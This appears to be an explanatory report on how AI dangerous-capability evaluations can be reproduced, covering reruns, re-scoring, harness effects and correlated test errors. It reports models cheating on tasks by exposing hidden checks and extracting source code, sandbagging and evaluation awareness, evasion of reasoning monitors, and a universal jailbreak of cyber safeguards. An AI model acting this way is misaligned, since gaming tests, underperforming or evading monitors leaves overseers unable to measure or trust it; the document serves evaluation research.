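The auditor who re-marked the 120 biology answers reproduced one part of the developer's result. This check could reveal bad marking, but not an unlucky run or a badly chosen set of questions, because the auditor did not run the model again or write new questions. "Reproduction" can mean re-marking the answers, rerunning the model or writing new questions, and a score confirmed by one of these checks may not be confirmed by the others.

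### Four kinds of reproduction

The simplest kind of reproduction is to give the same questions to the same model again and compare the scores. Both runs use the same answer key, so a wrong answer in the key will distort both scores equally.

In a confidential rerun, another party repeats the test after agreeing not to disclose the questions. Its staff have no reason to report only the best of several runs, and they may notice settings that the test's owner forgot to mention.

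Re-scoring means marking saved transcripts a second time, which doesn't require access to the model. However, a transcript shows only what the model did with the tools it had, so a reviewer who suspects weak elicitation can't measure its effect.

Finally, a second team can write new questions from the same threat model and test the model on those. If the two results agree, the original finding probably didn't depend on leaked or faulty questions. But both teams are testing the same bottleneck, which may be the wrong one.

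| Kind of reproduction | What it can expose | Who can do it when the questions are private |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same items | Chance variation and errors in the setup | The owner |
| Confidential rerun | The same, plus selective reporting of runs | Anyone the owner admits |
| Re-scoring transcripts | Wrong marks, cheating and refusals | Anyone the owner admits, since transcripts usually contain the questions |
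| Writing new items | Leaks, training towards the test and faulty questions | Anyone with access to the model and a sufficiently detailed threat model |

Outsiders can work without the owner's permission only if they write new questions, and to do that they need to know what the questions should cover. If a developer says only that it tests whether its model helps "moderately skilled actors," a second team has almost nothing to work from. The fuller report described earlier, which names the actor and the obstacle, would give them enough to start.

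### Why the same questions give different scores

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Evaluators can set this randomness to zero, but the answers still vary, partly because of how the provider's servers group requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that models served under the same name by different providers may also differ materially in ability. One provider may allow the model less text at a time, or store its weights less precisely to save money. The network advises evaluators to compare their early results with published scores and investigate any large gap. For a private test, a second party could first run a public benchmark to check that it has a working copy of the model.

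Sometimes nobody can rerun the original test because the model is no longer available. When METR (2026) changed its set of software tasks and the program that runs them, it recalculated its estimates for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were unavailable, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the program. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which is fairly reassuring because both the tasks and the program had changed.

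Changing the harness can change a score much more than chance does. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

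| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but at different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap was about 36 percentage points. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

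ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but the older model was tested with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

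OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The original harness had discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra make the explanation credible.

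ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability, but the same thing could happen in a test that does. A developer might report that its model can complete a long cyberattack, and an outsider with a simpler harness might then see it fail every time. The outsider's failure to reproduce the result wouldn't show that it was wrong, because an attacker could use the better harness.

### Matching the reproduction to the claim

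In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different setup for each.

A capability claim describes what a model can do when evaluators try hard to bring out its best performance. To test one, evaluators need the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was on AISI's cyber ranges, they have found only a lower bound on the model's capability.

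To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. They can use one harness for every model or a fixed group of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's tests of software tasks as an example.

To check a claim about how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, evaluators need to imitate the strongest credible attacker. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method repeatedly over long tasks. Someone who tried to reproduce the finding by typing in a few requests might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

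A second party therefore needs to know which kind of claim it is checking before it chooses a harness. It also needs to look for five distortions that OpenAI lists. The last column of the table shows which form of reproduction is most likely to reveal each one.

| Distortion | What happens | How a second party could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut | Re-score the transcripts |
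| Refusals | The model declines tasks it may be able to do | Re-score the transcripts, then rerun the test with a helpful-only version |
| Contamination | The model has seen the answers or can look them up | Write new items |
| Broken problems | Faulty tasks or scoring make the model look less able | Read the original items, or write new ones |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | No reliable method |

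Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, is the hardest problem to detect by repeating the test. The model will probably do the same in a rerun, and it may also recognise new questions on the same subject. Its consistently low scores would then look like strong evidence of safety.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform by letting it know that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly on each test. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate thinking, showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew its alignment was being tested. The result is therefore reassuring about the model's behavior in that test, but less so about how it would behave if it didn't suspect it was being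 tested.

Reviewers can find such signs only if the developer gives them the traces, as OpenAI has done for METR and Apollo since GPT-5. Even then, a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If this trend continues, saved transcripts will become less useful for detecting sandbagging.

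### How re-scoring changed METR's estimates

METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length means how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

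Before finishing an estimate, METR looks for runs in which the model cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score.

This review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about six by changing only how the model's answers were marked.

How cheating was scored mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden checks, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published the estimate under three scoring rules.

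| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at long tasks and appears to succeed in 33, but cheats in 12 of those. If the reviewers count the 12 as successes, the model's success rate is 33 out of 60, or 55%. If they count them as failures, it is 21 out of 60, or 35%. If they leave them out, it is 21 out of 48, or about 44%. Only the first rule puts the model above 50% on tasks of this length.

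None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Leaving out those runs avoids guessing, but for GPT-5.6 Sol doing so left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The choice is harder in a dangerous-capability test. A model that extracts hidden source code during a programming test has shown some skill at gaining unauthorized access, even though it hasn't shown that it can program. If the threat model is about hacking, a reviewer who marks the run as a failure could discard relevant evidence. It would be better to report the cheating separately, along with the score under each rule.

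### Comparing old questions with new ones

Suppose a second team tries to reproduce the imaginary biology result, in which the model scored 60% and the biologists 55%. The team can't see the original 120 questions, so it writes 120 new ones about the same obstacle. The model scores 51% on these.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the first result. If each set is a random sample of possible questions, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points for each score and about 6.4 for the difference between them, so chance could easily produce a nine-point gap.

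The new questions may also be harder. To find out, the second team has to recruit biologists of similar skill and give them the new test. If their median score is 46%, the model is five points ahead of them, just as it was in the original test. If the team reused the old baseline of 55% to save money, it would conclude that the model was worse than the experts.

Rerunning the original questions would produce much closer agreement, but it would be less informative. SecureBio's small margins of error for GPT-5.5, for example, probably covered only the variation between runs, not the choice of questions. Two parties could therefore get almost exactly the same score, even though another equally good set of questions would have given a score several points different.

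### Attempts by institutes and developers

Government institutes have tried to make their tests comparable across countries. Their international network includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its guidance says that evaluators should always mark different models' answers the same way, but may adapt the prompts if they want to see the best each model can do. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and plans to work next on tests of agents.

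In the institutes' joint tests of agents, language models usually marked more leniently than human reviewers, as noted earlier. An institute that relied on automated marks would therefore often have judged the agents safer than one that used human reviewers, even if the agents had behaved identically. Joint exercises are well suited to finding such disagreements, but they are less useful for checking whether the test itself is good, because all the institutes share its design.

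AISI and OpenAI have both assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every run. OpenAI determined that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to a system card passage that thezvi quotes. The two results are consistent, although AISI did not apply OpenAI's threshold.

The agreement between OpenAI and AISI is stronger evidence if OpenAI relied on its own tests rather than AISI's runs, because the configuration error in Zero Energy then couldn't explain why both found the model so capable.

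It is harder for two parties to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurement was very uncertain, so it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. If those scores were too low, OpenAI and METR could both have underestimated the model for the same reason.

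METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When two tests share the same mistake

Agreement between two tests is reassuring only if the tests are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two teams each have a test that wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models. If the tests' errors are independent, 4% of dangerous models (20% × 20%) will pass both.

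Now suppose the teams wrote their questions from the same threat model, and a flaw in that threat model causes half of each test's errors. The flaw might be an assumption that attackers will get stuck on failed experiments, when some dangerous models help by offering a route that avoids those experiments. This flaw makes both tests give the wrong answer for the same 100 of the 1,000 models.

Each test also wrongly clears 100 of the remaining 900 models because of its own faults, such as bad questions or marking. If those faults are independent, the chance that both tests miss a given one of these models is 1/9 × 1/9, or 1/81, which adds about 11 models. In total, both tests clear about 111 of the 1,000 dangerous models, or 11%, nearly three times as many as if all their errors were independent.

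More tests from the same threat model would hardly help.

| Tests a model must pass | Dangerous models cleared if all errors are independent | Dangerous models cleared if the tests share a flawed threat model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 40 | 111 |
| Three | 8 | 101 |

More tests based on the original threat model would still clear the 100 dangerous models that its flaw affects. With a third such test, 101 dangerous models would pass all three. If the third test instead came from a separately built threat model, and its errors were independent of those in the first two tests, it would wrongly clear only 20% of the 111 dangerous models that had passed both, or about 22.

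The same reasoning applies to anything else the tests share. If two teams use the same weak harness, or the same lenient language model to mark the answers, their results may agree because of that shared weakness. Teams can change the harness or the marking model without seeing the original questions, and this usually takes less work than writing a new test.

New questions can check the original questions, but only a separately built threat model can check the assumption about where an attacker would get stuck. Building one is harder than writing new questions. A second group of specialists would have to start from the harm and work out the steps and bottlenecks before seeing the first group's work. They would still be only partly independent, because they might make the same mistake if they had read the same papers or trained in the same laboratories. An auditor could compare the two threat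 models in private and publish whether they identified the same bottleneck. If they didn't, the developer would need to test both bottlenecks.
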